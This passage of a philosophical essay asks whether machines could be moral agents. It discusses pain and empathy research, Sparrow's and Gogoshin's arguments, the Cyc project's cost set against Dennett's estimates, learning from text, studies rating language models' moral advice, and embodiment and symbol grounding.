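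The first prediction failed. The insula and mid-cingulate cortex became active in both the patients and the healthy group, as Christian Jarrett reported in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain* (2009). The second prediction had more support. Among the patients only, those with higher empathy scores had more activity in midline regions associated with perspective-taking. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, identifies the questionnaire as a measure of affective empathy, which means sharing others' feelings and not just recognising them. Activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex correlated with physical arousal in the healthy group but not in the patients, so the patients may have responded to other people's pain in a less bodily way.

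The scans don't show that the patients felt anything like the pain they saw. In a later study quoted in the NOI Group's *hard to ignore*, researchers applied pressure that would normally hurt to two people with the condition. Neither could feel pain, but the brain regions that usually respond to painful stimuli responded normally. Activity in these regions is therefore poor evidence of pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* points out that the regions may respond to anything that grabs attention, and that the patients may have relied on more deliberate reasoning about other people's feelings. The study also found that dulling people's own pain through hypnosis weakened their brains' responses to pain in others. People who can feel pain may therefore use that ability when they see someone hurt, even if patients who can't feel it find another way.

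These patients are ordinary adults, and nobody proposes to excuse them from moral responsibility, so a moral agent doesn't need to have felt physical pain. Véliz can accept this, since she requires only some acquaintance with pain. She points out that someone who has never given birth can still want to relieve a woman's labour pains. The patients have presumably been lonely, afraid or bereaved, and Jarrett suggests they may have drawn on this kind of psychological pain. The studies don't rule out Véliz's weaker claim, that an agent must have suffered in some way.

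They also don't show what happens when much more is missing. Apart from physical pain, these patients share almost everything with the people they judge. They grew up with family and friends, and saw people wince and cry. A machine that had learned about pain from descriptions, and had never been afraid or sad, would lack the experiences that may have helped the patients. It might do worst when the victim can't react, as with an unconscious patient or a baby too weak to cry.

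Someone who knows that she underestimates pain can ask people how much something hurts, or assume that it hurts a lot. If she does neither, we can blame her. A machine could also ask or assume the worst, if it knew what it was bad at judging.

### Sparrow's argument from human lives

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021) says a moral agent must share far more than a modicum of human experience. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that ethics is personal in a way that science is not. He imagines a man, Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma. If doctors stop treating Zack, he will most likely die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will most likely live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app that can replicate the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and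 sleeps easily that night.

Sparrow thinks Adam's reasoning is a caricature of moral thought. In Hills's terms, Adam has access to a moral compass but isn't one himself. Sparrow contrasts him with Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, and Charles, who trusts a good garage to repair his car. Neither does anything wrong, because it doesn't matter who does the sum or finds the fault, as long as they get it right. Adam's decision is different because it is *his*. If he comes to regret it, he can't console himself with having followed the best advice.

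Sparrow accepts that people can give each other good moral advice, but he thinks its value depends on who gives it. Someone who has faced a similar decision can "stand behind" their words, and their life shows whether they understand what is at stake. Their face and tone of voice also help us judge how seriously they mean it. The same sentence can be profound when a moral exemplar says it and banal when it is printed on a tea towel. A machine has no such life, and no face or body expressive enough for us to tell a wise machine from a foolish one. Sparrow concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, and that at most they can advise us as a book can.

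*On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin 2023) replies directly by changing the example. An AI called Hal has spent so much time with Adam that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide, time is running out, and he has considered flipping a coin. Nobody knows Zack better than Adam does, and nobody knows Adam better than Hal does, so Adam asks Hal. This seems much more reasonable than using the app, and Adam is still responsible for the decision. But Hal only tells Adam what Adam's own values imply, so the example doesn't show that Hal has moral authority of its own. Gogoshin admits that the example doesn't make Hal an ethical expert.

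Gogoshin also defends taking moral advice from a tea towel. A person might read a moral message on one, think it over and decide to live by it, without knowing anything about who wrote it. Sparrow could agree, since he allows that books can help us think. But the example shows that good moral advice can sometimes persuade us without relying on the life experience of whoever gives it.

A more basic problem with using moral authority to decide who is a moral agent is that we hold people responsible even when they lack it. An eighteen-year-old who has never lost anyone may have nothing useful to say to Adam, but we would still blame her for stealing from him. Dennett's chauvinist has no moral authority on how to treat women, but we hold him responsible for how he treats them. So even if no machine could give advice worth having, some machine might still be to blame for what it did.

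Sparrow's argument about remorse addresses agency more directly. He says that a machine can't act ethically unless we can make sense of the idea that it might feel remorse for what it has done. We would have to be able to imagine guilt blighting its life, or forgiveness transforming it. Sparrow can still hold a killer who feels no remorse responsible, because we can easily imagine a human being feeling it. But he argues that no amount of output from a machine could settle whether its remorse was real, and that without a difference between real and false remorse, it makes no sense to attribute remorse to the machine.

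Gogoshin replies that remorse may be how morality works in human beings but not the only way it could work. Perhaps a machine could notice what matters morally and act on it without being able to feel or express remorse. Many human wrongs come from weakness of will, impulsiveness or inattention, and it isn't clear that machines would be especially prone to these. One can also question Sparrow's step from how hard it is to recognise remorse in a machine to whether the machine has any. He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that we normally see emotions in people's faces and bodies and don't infer them from evidence. Someone who rejects that view can accept everything he says about the difficulty of recognising a machine's remorse and still think that it might feel remorse nobody could verify.

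Sparrow limits his conclusion to "the foreseeable future", though he struggles to imagine it ever changing. He allows that we could attribute remorse to machines if their bodily expressions and their place in our daily lives made them as real to us as other people are. The Cog team hoped to build something close to this, but Dennett wanted a humanoid body so that the machine could learn about people. For Sparrow, a body and a shared life matter because they would let people recognise the machine's remorse.

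Dennett's own method gives some support to Sparrow's concern with the people who judge. At the end of his essay, Dennett says we judge whether HAL was justified by putting ourselves in HAL's place. This becomes less reliable the less HAL has in common with us.

### From no overlap to full overlap

The table below orders beings by how much of human life they share. Each author appears with the first being that author would accept, or at least not rule out, as a moral agent, provided the being also meets the author's other conditions for responsibility. The order is rough because the authors disagree about which experiences matter as well as how many.

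| What the being shares with us | Example | Who begins to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside one narrow task | A chess computer | None of these authors |
| Knowledge of human life, from reports alone | A machine that people have told about pain, fear and promises | Semler; Dennett, in principle |
| Years of dealings with people, but no feelings | A household robot that has never felt anything | Gogoshin, who does not rule it out |
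| Some pain and pleasure | A machine that can be hurt but has never grieved | Véliz, unless moral emotions are also necessary |
| Remorse and similar feelings, and a life among people who can recognise them | A robot with an expressive face and body that lives as one of us | National Humanities Center; Sparrow, who would doubt that it was still a machine |
| Everything except one kind of experience | A person born unable to feel pain | Everyone already accepts it |
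| A full human life | An ordinary adult | Everyone already accepts it |

The National Humanities Center essay is so far down the table because it says that blaming a misbehaving robot as we blame each other would make sense only if the robot could feel such things as remorse and wounded pride. If the robot has no sensations, the essay says we should send it back to the factory, as we would a faulty vacuum cleaner. If it can feel pain, we could also threaten it.

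Dennett's machine with the invented past doesn't fit neatly anywhere in the table, because it remembers a full human life but has lived none of it. Dennett would treat it like someone who had really lived that life. Véliz would presumably ask whether it can feel anything now, and whether it knows from its memories what pain is like. Sparrow would object that the life behind its words never happened. It could sincerely tell Adam that it had once sat beside its own dying father, even though it never had a father.

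## Three ways to get world knowledge

Dennett's case for a real childhood depends on how long it would take somebody to write the machine's invented past, including the dying father. He put the number of necessary items of world knowledge in the millions, if not billions. He called these items "logically independent", meaning that none follows from the others, so the total excludes facts that the machine could work out for itself. He considered only two ways to supply them, hand-coding and learning from the real world.

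### Why nobody can finish the list

Suppose a friend is asleep in your spare room and the smoke alarm in the hall starts to chirp at two in the morning. Most adults would let him sleep. One chirp every minute or so usually means the battery is low, whereas a fire would set off a loud, insistent alarm. Your friend can't do anything about the battery that you can't, and people don't like being woken for nothing.

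But you should wake him if you smell smoke. If the chirping alarm is in his room, he is probably awake already. If you have to put a ladder next to his bed to reach it, you should speak first, because a figure standing over him in the dark would frighten him. If you have no spare battery, taking out the old one will leave him asleep in a house without a working alarm, and he might want to know that. And if it's a carbon monoxide alarm and you aren't sure what the chirps mean, you should get him out of bed, even if that turns out to be unnecessary.

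Each of these points takes only a sentence to write down, but hardly anyone would think of them before the situation arose, and a reader could easily add ten more. Most are about batteries, ladders and sleep, and very few are about morality, but someone who didn't know them could do the wrong thing with the best intentions.

Douglas Lenat, who founded the Cyc project, gave examples in *CYC* (1995) of what his team was writing down, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. He pointed out that textbooks and encyclopedias, even those for children, are unlikely to contain such statements, because writers assume everyone knows them. Saying one aloud would probably confuse or insult the listener.

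These statements also have exceptions. You can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, but a heart surgeon can see the heart during an operation, and nobody can see either in total darkness. Lenat's team first gave each statement a numerical degree of certainty, but nobody knew whether the right number was 0.99982 or something slightly different. They eventually treated most statements as true by default and recorded the contexts in which each one held. That is more sensible, but someone then has to describe the contexts as well.

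Some philosophers have made the stronger claim that common sense is a bodily skill nobody could put into explicit statements. Dennett's objection didn't depend on that claim. He objected that there is too much common-sense knowledge, even though everything in the smoke alarm example is easy to state.

### Writing it down

Lenat began work on Cyc in 1984, and it became the most determined attempt anyone has made to write common sense down. Cyc stores each item as a sentence in a formal logical language. For example, "People love their children" becomes the rule that whenever x is a person and y is x's child, x loves y. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) shows how a program could use this rule to work out whether a man is smiling when he sees his daughter take her first step. The program also has rules that a daughter is a child, that a first step is an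 accomplishment, that the accomplishments of those we love make us happy, that happy people smile, and that someone who sees an event knows who is doing what. It assumes that the man is not smiling, combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction, and concludes that he is smiling. Since every rule has exceptions, the conclusion is very likely but not certain.

Cyc's staff found the rules by reading random pieces of text and asking what the writer had taken for granted. One example was "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that the wet head belongs to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", they know that the roof belongs to the barn. They are relying on the knowledge that horses have heads, and that barns have roofs but no heads. The staff then looked for the most general version that was still usually true, perhaps that animals have heads. Then they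 added the facts that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse.

General rules save much of the work of entering facts one by one. Recording separately that a moose is not a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take about a hundred million rules. Cyc's staff instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other. Dennett counted only independent items, so his count already allows for savings like this.

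By 1995 Cyc had about a million hand-written axioms, which had taken a person-century of work. Lenat and Marcus put the total in 2023 at tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years. In *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, Liu gives 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million.

Dennett's estimate for HAL, "hundreds of efficiently organized person-centuries", means at least 200, and anything up to 900 would still fit the phrase.

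| | Person-centuries | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc by 1995 | 1 | 100 |
| Cyc by 2023 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Dennett's estimate, lowest reading | 200 | 20,000 |
| Dennett's estimate, highest reading | 900 | 90,000 |

So over four decades Cyc received a tenth of the work that Dennett thought necessary on the lowest reading of his estimate, and about 2% on the highest. He would have expected this not to produce anything like HAL, but Cyc's failure doesn't prove that the full amount of work would also have failed.

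Dennett didn't explain how he reached his estimate, but it fits the pace of work on Cyc. Liu's figures come to 15,000 rules per person-year. At that rate, a billion rules would take about 67,000 person-years, or 670 person-centuries. If "millions" of items were enough, as the lower end of Dennett's count implies, 30 million rules should have given Cyc something like HAL's knowledge of the world, but there is no sign that they did. Perhaps the real number is closer to a billion, or perhaps no list of rules would be enough, however long, and Cyc's record doesn't show which.

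Organising the work may have been a bigger obstacle than paying for it. Cyc cost roughly 100,000 dollars per person-year, so Dennett's estimate comes to between 2 and 9 billion dollars, which a government or a large company could find if it wanted the result badly enough. But when Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, experimented with larger teams, total output generally went down, because the work became less coherent and reporting chains grew longer. A team of fifty, about the size of Cyc's, would need four hundred years to put in 20,000 person-years. Dennett assumes that somebody has solved this problem when he writes "efficiently organized".

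Lenat planned to write only about a million axioms by hand, to "prime the pump." Cyc would then know enough to learn from reading, beginning in the mid-1990s. If this had worked, Dennett's estimate would have been far too high. Cyc reached the first million on schedule, but its staff kept writing rules by hand for decades and added tens of millions more.

Bryson (2006), in *The attentional spotlight*, reports that Cycorp had to start over several times after finding that it had represented its knowledge in the wrong way. She adds that customers used the product for data mining and that no one thought Cycorp had produced an intelligent entity. Bryson came from the rival camp, having been a graduate student on the Cog project, but later accounts are similar. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Cyc spotting a possible case of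 insider dealing. An organisational chart indicated that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who do so know each other. Cycorp now sells products for running hospitals and supply chains, and G2's software marketplace listing, *Cyc*, mentions billing codes and disputes over denied claims.

Liu concludes that Cyc still shows no evidence of general intelligence, and says the company's secrecy has made matters worse. The secrecy also slightly weakens that conclusion, because outsiders have had little chance to test the system. Still, Dennett's second premise has held up well. Nobody has written down enough world knowledge for a moral agent, and the people who tried hardest found that hiring more people didn't speed up the work.

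### Living it

Two adults who looked after a robot full-time for eighteen years would put in 36 person-years, less than 2% of what Cyc took. They would have to do it only once, because the manufacturer could copy the result. But this leaves out the work of the engineers, who would first have to build a robot that could learn from being looked after. Dennett himself said in 1994 that anything able to learn must start with "a great deal of unlearned design", and the more of that design people have to write, the less work raising the robot would save.

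Turing Award winner Yann LeCun made the best-known numerical argument for learning from life in a March 2024 post, which compared the data that reach a four-year-old's eyes with the text used to train a large language model. *Yann LeCun joins Logical Intelligence as founding chair of research board* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds "world models", systems meant to understand and navigate physical surroundings.

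A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and LeCun assumed that each carries ten bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

For the language model, he assumed ten trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, at two bytes each:

10^13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes

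On these figures, the child has taken in more than fifty times as much data as the model, although a person reading twelve hours a day would need about 100,000 years to read the model's training text.

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. In talks in 2025, LeCun assumed one byte per fibre per second instead of ten, and compared the child with a newer model trained on 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. The totals are then nearly equal, at about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10^14 for the model. Most of this change came from the lower estimate for the optic nerve.

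A more serious objection is that bytes measure how much data a channel carries, not how much a child learns from it. On LeCun's assumptions, a child's eyes send as many bytes while she stares at the ceiling as while she watches her parents argue. Most of what she sees at one moment is almost identical to what she saw the moment before. If each of Cyc's 30 million rules takes up 100 bytes, the whole collection comes to 3 billion bytes. At LeCun's original rate of 20 million bytes a second, a child's eyes send that much in two and a half minutes. Nobody thinks she learns as much in that time as forty years of work put into Cyc. Children born blind receive almost none of these bytes, yet they grow up to be adults whom we hold responsible for what they do.

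The content of the bytes also matters. A child can see that a cup spills when it tips, but a promise has no particular appearance, so she learns about promises by talking to people and seeing how they react when she breaks one. LeCun's comparison gives a good reason to think that children see a great deal that nobody has written down, especially about how objects behave, but a weaker reason to think that this is the knowledge a moral agent needs.

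### Reading it

A language model learns by predicting text, rather than from rules that programmers enter or from a life of its own. During training, it receives some text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows a little more probable. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

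At first the model can improve by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. After that, it often has to use information about what the text describes to predict better. For example, in "The alarm chirped all night, so in the morning she went out and bought a new…", "battery" is a good guess and "sofa" is a poor one, although people buy both. A model that has learned the connection between chirping and batteries will predict better here and in every other text that depends on it. It can learn this connection without any writer stating it, as long as many writers took it for granted in what they wrote.

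The words on the page depend on what the writer left out, so a system that has to predict those words gets indirect evidence about what is missing. This answers Lenat's point that common sense is missing from books. He described Cyc's work as "automating the white space in documents", meaning supplying what writers leave out. Cyc's own staff relied on this kind of evidence when they worked backwards from the sentence about the wet horse to the fact that barns don't have heads.

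Lenat had considered learning from text but deliberately put it off. His example was the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the police, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it refers to the demonstrators. Lenat said that statistics on which words occur together don't resolve such ambiguities, whereas knowing a few things about police and demonstrators makes them trivial. He argued that since learning "occurs at the fringe of what one already knows", a machine would need a large stock of knowledge before it could read. He dismissed attempts to avoid hand-coding that knowledge as "free-lunch tactics".

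Dennett assumed much the same about HAL's "electronic childhood". He left out the third option partly because he and Lenat, who disagreed about much else, agreed about what learning requires. Computers of the time also couldn't have done it. Dennett described Cog's brain in 1994 as 64 processors with a megabyte of memory each. The text in LeCun's first calculation would fill all 64 megabytes about 300,000 times.

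Researchers later turned sentence pairs like Lenat's into a standard test of common sense, the Winograd schema challenge, in which a system has to work out what a pronoun refers to. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) reports that researchers have declared this test obsolete, and that language models have also passed two harder successors, Winogrande and HellaSwag. Lenat was right that simple counts of neighbouring words would not be enough, but wrong to conclude that a machine would need a large store of hand-written rules to get the rest from text.

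It is less clear whether these results show knowledge. Lenat and Marcus argued in 2023 that language models produce what is plausible, not necessarily what is correct. They reported that ChatGPT said Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also answered wrongly when asked whether skateboard wheels that weren't round would work as well as round ones. These examples are now mainly of historical interest, because by 2025, according to Barandiaran and Almendros, the leading models matched or exceeded human accuracy on many tests of reasoning and common sense. But they warn that high average scores can hide "pockets of unpredictable failure", which makes the results harder to interpret. We can safely infer that a person who explains why Romeo's death is sad knows that he is dead, but we can't always make a similar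 inference about a machine.

But Dennett's "modicum" of understanding allows for large gaps. A language model can answer sensibly about the sleeping guest, the smell of smoke and the ladder by the bed, although nobody gave it rules about them and it has never slept. It may lack knowledge of how things feel and how to move.

### Tests of moral judgement

Knowledge about smoke alarms is useful to a moral agent only if the agent can apply it to a decision. Several researchers have therefore studied how people rate language models' moral judgements.

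In 2024, Aharoni and colleagues gave a representative sample of 299 adults in the United States pairs of passages evaluating moral situations. In each pair, a person had written one passage and the language model GPT-4 had written the other. Participants, who did not know that a machine had written any of the passages, rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness and intelligence. When the researchers then told them that one passage in each pair came from a computer, participants identified it more often than chance would predict. GPT-4 therefore failed to pass as human, possibly because its answers were too good.

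Dillion and colleagues (2025) made a stricter comparison in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. In their first study, 501 Americans rated moral explanations by an older model, GPT-3.5, above those of a representative sample of other Americans. In the second, 900 Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

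The small difference matters less than the model keeping up with a professional ethicist at all. A system needs to take account of families, money, friendship and a good deal else to give acceptable advice on 50 readers' problems. But the participants were judging how good the advice *seemed*. They didn't have the problems themselves, and nobody followed the advice to see whether it worked. The model's clear and confident prose probably helped too. GPT-4o may also have seen some of the dilemmas and Appiah's answers in training, since the column is well known.

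Julia Haas and colleagues argued in 2026 that tests of this kind measure moral performance, not moral competence. A system performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, but it is competent only if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model that advises you to let your guest sleep might do so because it took account of the chirp, the battery and his need for rest, or because similar questions in its training text usually ended with someone going back to bed. Both processes produce the same answer, so we can't tell from a rating of that answer which one the model used.

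One could test for the difference by changing details. If the guest's name changes from Tom to Thomas, the advice should stay the same. If there is a smell of smoke, the advice should change, and if the smell turns out to come from a neighbour's barbecue, it should probably change back. A system that had only learned a typical ending would probably fail somewhere in a long series of such changes. Porter's experiments, in which models revised their judgements under social pressure, were a partial test of this kind, but they didn't separate changes that ought to matter from changes in wording.

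For Brophy, reliable performance is enough. He suggests treating moral justification as a standard of performance that the public can assess, whatever happens inside the machine. This standard may be reasonable for a company deciding whether to use a system, but it can't settle whether the system is a moral agent, and Brophy doesn't claim it does.

Haas's distinction is a weaker objection to a claim about knowledge than to one about moral competence. Dennett's third premise concerns where a machine can get its world knowledge, and a machine can have that knowledge without using it for the right reasons. People often know that an act is wrong and do it anyway, and a model may do the same. So the tests could support learning from text as a source of world knowledge even if they were no evidence of moral competence. Memorisation would undermine them, because a system that repeats an answer to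 a familiar dilemma may know very little about the situation. But the results on common sense, the ratings of advice and the ability to handle new details together make it unlikely that memorisation explains all of the findings.

### Borrowed experience

Defenders of Dennett have a good reply, which is that the text came from people with bodies. Somebody once lay awake listening to a smoke alarm, and somebody was once shaken awake for no good reason and complained about it online. If a language model has information about these things, it is because millions of people lived through them and wrote about them. On this view, the model still depends on embodied learning, because its information comes from what people learned through their bodies.

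Barandiaran and Almendros come close to this when they describe the training text as a "textual embodiment" and language models as a library that talks. They treat the text as more than a neutral store of facts, which seems right because what people write depends on what they have seen, wanted and feared. But they don't think textual embodiment makes the model an autonomous agent or gives it a living body.

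Dennett compares growing up to filming the actors in *Schindler's List* instead of drawing every frame, and the comparison fits the reply well. A language model's makers didn't have to film anything, because people had already written down a great deal of what happened to them. The model also resembles several of Dennett's histories for HAL. Like the brain in a vat or the copied mind, it inherits from human childhoods, but from a vast number of them, and it has no single person's memories. In other ways it resembles Clarke's version, the last on the list, in which HAL never had a body and learned English in a few weeks.

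The reply is correct about where the knowledge came from, but it doesn't save the third premise. Dennett was comparing ways to build a machine, and he concluded that the machine itself, or a prototype that manufacturers could copy, should go through years of embodied learning. If it's enough that somebody had a body, nobody needs to raise a robot. Cyc would meet that standard too, since its staff had bodies and drew on their own experience when they wrote rules about horses. Dennett's contrast between coding by hand and learning by living would then disappear, and the premise would say only that knowledge of human life comes from human lives, which hardly anyone disputes.

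The word "only" is therefore too strong. Dennett wrote in 1996 that years of embodied learning were the only practical way to get world knowledge. That may have been true of the methods available then, since he had good reason to reject hand-coding and no machine could learn much about the world by reading. It is no longer true of world knowledge in general, because language models have acquired a very large amount of it without embodied learning. But *some* of the knowledge a moral agent needs may still be missing from text, or be there in a form that a machine without a body can't use. Anyone defending this narrower claim would have to say what that knowledge is, and why an agent without it couldn't be to blame for leaving a friend asleep in a house full of smoke.

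## What a body adds to knowledge

If text leaves out some of the knowledge that a moral agent needs, a good candidate is knowing how hard to pull when helping someone out of a chair. A granddaughter helping an old woman up from a low armchair pulls on her forearm quite hard at first, then less as the weight comes off the chair, without bruising the arm or letting go too soon. She couldn't say how much force she used, and nobody has written down the amount for that arm and that chair. Whether a machine needs a body to acquire this knowledge depends on what counts as a body, and people in this dispute mean very different things by the word.

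### Six kinds of embodiment

Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, distinguishes six meanings.

| Kind | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | The system and its surroundings can change each other's state | A granite outcrop in the wind |
| Historical | The system's present abilities come from a history of such contact | A program that organised itself instead of following an explicit design |
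| Physical | A material body, which on stricter versions must have sensors and motors | A chair or, on the stricter versions, a wheeled robot |
| Organismoid | A body with roughly the form and senses of a living thing | Cog |
| Organismic | A living body that produces and maintains itself | A cricket |
| Social | Posture, gesture and expression that play a part in dealings with others | Two people talking face to face |

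Researchers trying to define embodiment precisely gave the example of a granite outcrop. The wind acts on the rock and the rock changes the flow of air, so the rock counts as embodied. A chatbot also counts, because what people type changes its state and its replies change what they type next. If embodiment means only this, it is true but not very interesting that a moral agent needs a body.

An organismoid body needs to resemble a living one only in some ways. Ziemke describes a small wheeled robot that imitated the way crickets find one another by sound. It looked nothing like a cricket, but its two microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears. This spacing helped pick out the right frequencies, so the robot needed less internal processing. A body can therefore replace some of the knowledge or calculation that a machine would otherwise need.

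Dennett's requirement combines two items from the table. He wanted HAL to have had a history in an organismoid body, but he didn't require HAL to keep that body afterwards. Parthemore and Whitby, who require a moral agent to be alive, want an organismic body. People who say that language models have no body usually mean something in between. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) points out that the models are physical, since they run on computers in data centres. He calls them disembodied because they don't interact in continuous time with a lasting, spatial world through a body that is in one place and does their perceiving and acting.

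Continuous time matters more than it may seem to. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and Shanahan notes that an operator could pause it indefinitely between two tokens without changing the answer. Nobody can pause a child who is catching a ball, because the ball keeps moving. The granddaughter can't stop to think halfway through either, because her grandmother's weight is on her arm.

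### Symbols and the things they are about

Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it is about. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could have this connection, and called the question the "symbol grounding problem". Suppose a machine stores the word "bruise" and links it to "skin", "blow" and "purple". Those words link only to other words, so the machine never reaches a bruise by following the links. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

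A body is one way to ground concepts, but not obviously the only one. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, which reviews research on how concepts get their meaning, says that the situation and the regularities of the environment can also ground concepts. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define grounding without mentioning a body. Their definition requires symbols to have consistent values that depend on something outside the symbols. A program that deletes a file, tries to open it and gets an error connects the word "file" to files in this way, but it has no such connection between "arm" and arms.

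In *Re: Dennett: Making a Conscious Robot*, a reply to a student's summary of Dennett's 1994 talk, Harnad (2000) agrees that robots escape the grounding problem, but only if they have real bodies and can do everything people can do. He calls this standard T3. A weaker standard, T2, requires a machine to match people only as a pen pal. By the T3 standard, Cog would be at most a toy fragment of what is needed.

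A simulated robot in a simulated world doesn't meet the standard either. Harnad says it would be nothing but "squiggles and squoggles" that we could interpret as a robot, just as we can interpret a simulated aeroplane as flying although it never leaves the ground. He grants that a good enough simulation would be a complete blueprint for the real thing.

Unlike Dennett, Harnad requires the robot to have a body now, whatever its past. He agrees with Dennett that a robot that grows up might be easier to design than one that starts with adult abilities, but he denies that a robot's abilities require a history of development.

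The aeroplane comparison is weaker for knowledge than for flying. A simulated plane takes nobody to Chicago, but a pilot who practises in a simulator learns something about flying. So even if a simulated robot understands nothing, its designers might be able to copy what it has learned into a robot with a real body. Harnad objects to treating the simulation itself as the robot.

Dennett preferred a real body for a different reason, though he said it secretes no "special vital juice" missing from a simulation. He suspected that people who design agents for a virtual world tend to overlook the hardest problems, because a virtual world contains only the problems its designers thought of. Cog's laboratory had three large red buttons for stopping the robot in an emergency. The team noticed that if a button cut the power to the motors, Cog's arms would crash down on whatever was underneath, possibly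 the person who had pressed it. A simulation would have included falling arms only if somebody had remembered to add them. In 1994 the team still hadn't agreed what "Stop!" should mean to Cog.

Dennett thought that the robot Cog made the grounding problem moot, because anything in Cog that might count as a symbol would automatically be connected with Cog's own situation, as surely as it would be in a child. If Cog ever said something about Chicago, people could determine whether it knew what it was talking about in the same way as they would for a young child. This argument avoids the grounding problem without solving it. Dennett had dismissed a version of the problem in 1969 and saw no need to argue about it again for a robot whose words could be about its own situation.

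This solution isn't available to a language model, which has no such situation. *Language writ large*, a 2025 article on what ChatGPT understands, says that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the capacity that lets people connect words to their referents. If so, that could matter for responsibility. Bakshi (2026), writing as a lawyer in *What General Intelligence Requires*, says that an agent whose symbols aren't connected to the shared world can't be a witness or a party to a contract. It would be odd to blame a machine for lying about an old woman's bruises if nothing it produced was about her.

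Dennett's own example suggests a reply, since most people who talk about Chicago have never been there. A man in Norway who asks whether it's cold in Chicago is still asking about the city, because he learned its name through a chain of speakers that goes back to people who had been there. A language model also learned its words from people who used them to talk about real things. But the man has at least felt cold, while the model has never perceived anything, and philosophers disagree about whether learning words this way is enough in its case.

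### Would a machine without a body generalise as we do?

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, and his brother Stuart argued that learning from examples doesn't solve the problem either. Any set of examples fits many rules, and a machine must share our needs and have a body like ours to pick the rule that people would pick.

Suppose somebody teaches a machine to be careful by warning it about an egg, a wine glass, a newborn baby and her grandmother's arm. Then it meets a large man with a sunburned back. People see at once that he needs the same care, at least if someone is about to slap him on the shoulder. But the machine might have learned to be careful with things that are small, or pale, or that its teacher handles slowly. Those rules fit the four examples as well as the right one, which is to be careful with whatever is easily broken or hurt. We choose the right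 rule without noticing that we've chosen anything, because we have broken things and hurt ourselves.

Ziemke quotes a later version of the argument, from 1996, in which Dreyfus said that nothing is more alien to us than a network with "no up/down, front/back orientation". Dreyfus thought such a network was overwhelmingly unlikely to generalise as we do, and that networks would have to be put into humanoid robots to do so. Dennett proposed the same remedy that year. He had already remarked that it was surprising for an AI group to concede something to the Dreyfus brothers, although he conceded it for practical reasons.

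In a related argument, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson held that people understand abstract ideas through metaphors from bodily life, so that we know what it is to grasp an idea because we have grasped objects. Ziemke notes that, on this view, a robot without a gripper could hardly understand the phrase. But people born without hands presumably understand it. Ziemke also notes that even if hands and legs are essential to thinking as we do, saying so doesn't explain why.

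Language models have largely refuted the Dreyfus argument's prediction for tasks that consist of producing words. They have no bodily sense of up or down, yet Americans judged their advice on fifty readers' dilemmas slightly better than a professional ethicist's. They would also have little trouble with the example of the sunburned man. A possible explanation is that people who write about eggs, babies and sunburn have already grouped them as human needs require, so a machine that learns from the text learns the grouping too. If so, the Dreyfus brothers may have been right that human needs explain why we generalise as we do, but wrong that each new learner must have those needs itself.

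This explanation applies only to what writers describe. They use "gently" for holding both the egg and the grandmother, but they rarely describe how the two grips differ. Text therefore gives a machine far fewer ready-made groupings to use when it generalises from one grip to another.

### Ma and Narayanan's argument

Some philosophers go further and deny that thinking requires senses at all. David Chalmers argues that there could in principle be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything, although he accepts serious limits on what it could think about. Such a being might be able to do arithmetic, but it is hard to see how it could know that it was hurting someone. The example is therefore a better answer to the claim that machines can't think than to any claim about moral agents.

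Ma and Narayanan take a middle position, that intelligence needs grounding but not a body. They mean physical embodiment, which they define as spatial presence in the physical world. From five established definitions of intelligence they extract four properties:

- motivation, which requires an agent to rank some states as better than others;
- the ability to predict what comes next;
- an understanding of cause and effect;
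- the ability to learn from experience.

They argue that an agent with all four would be intelligent under each of the definitions. Prediction needs no grounding, as language models show. The other three need it because the agent has to connect its symbols with results in an environment outside them. But that environment can be digital, so a body is unnecessary.

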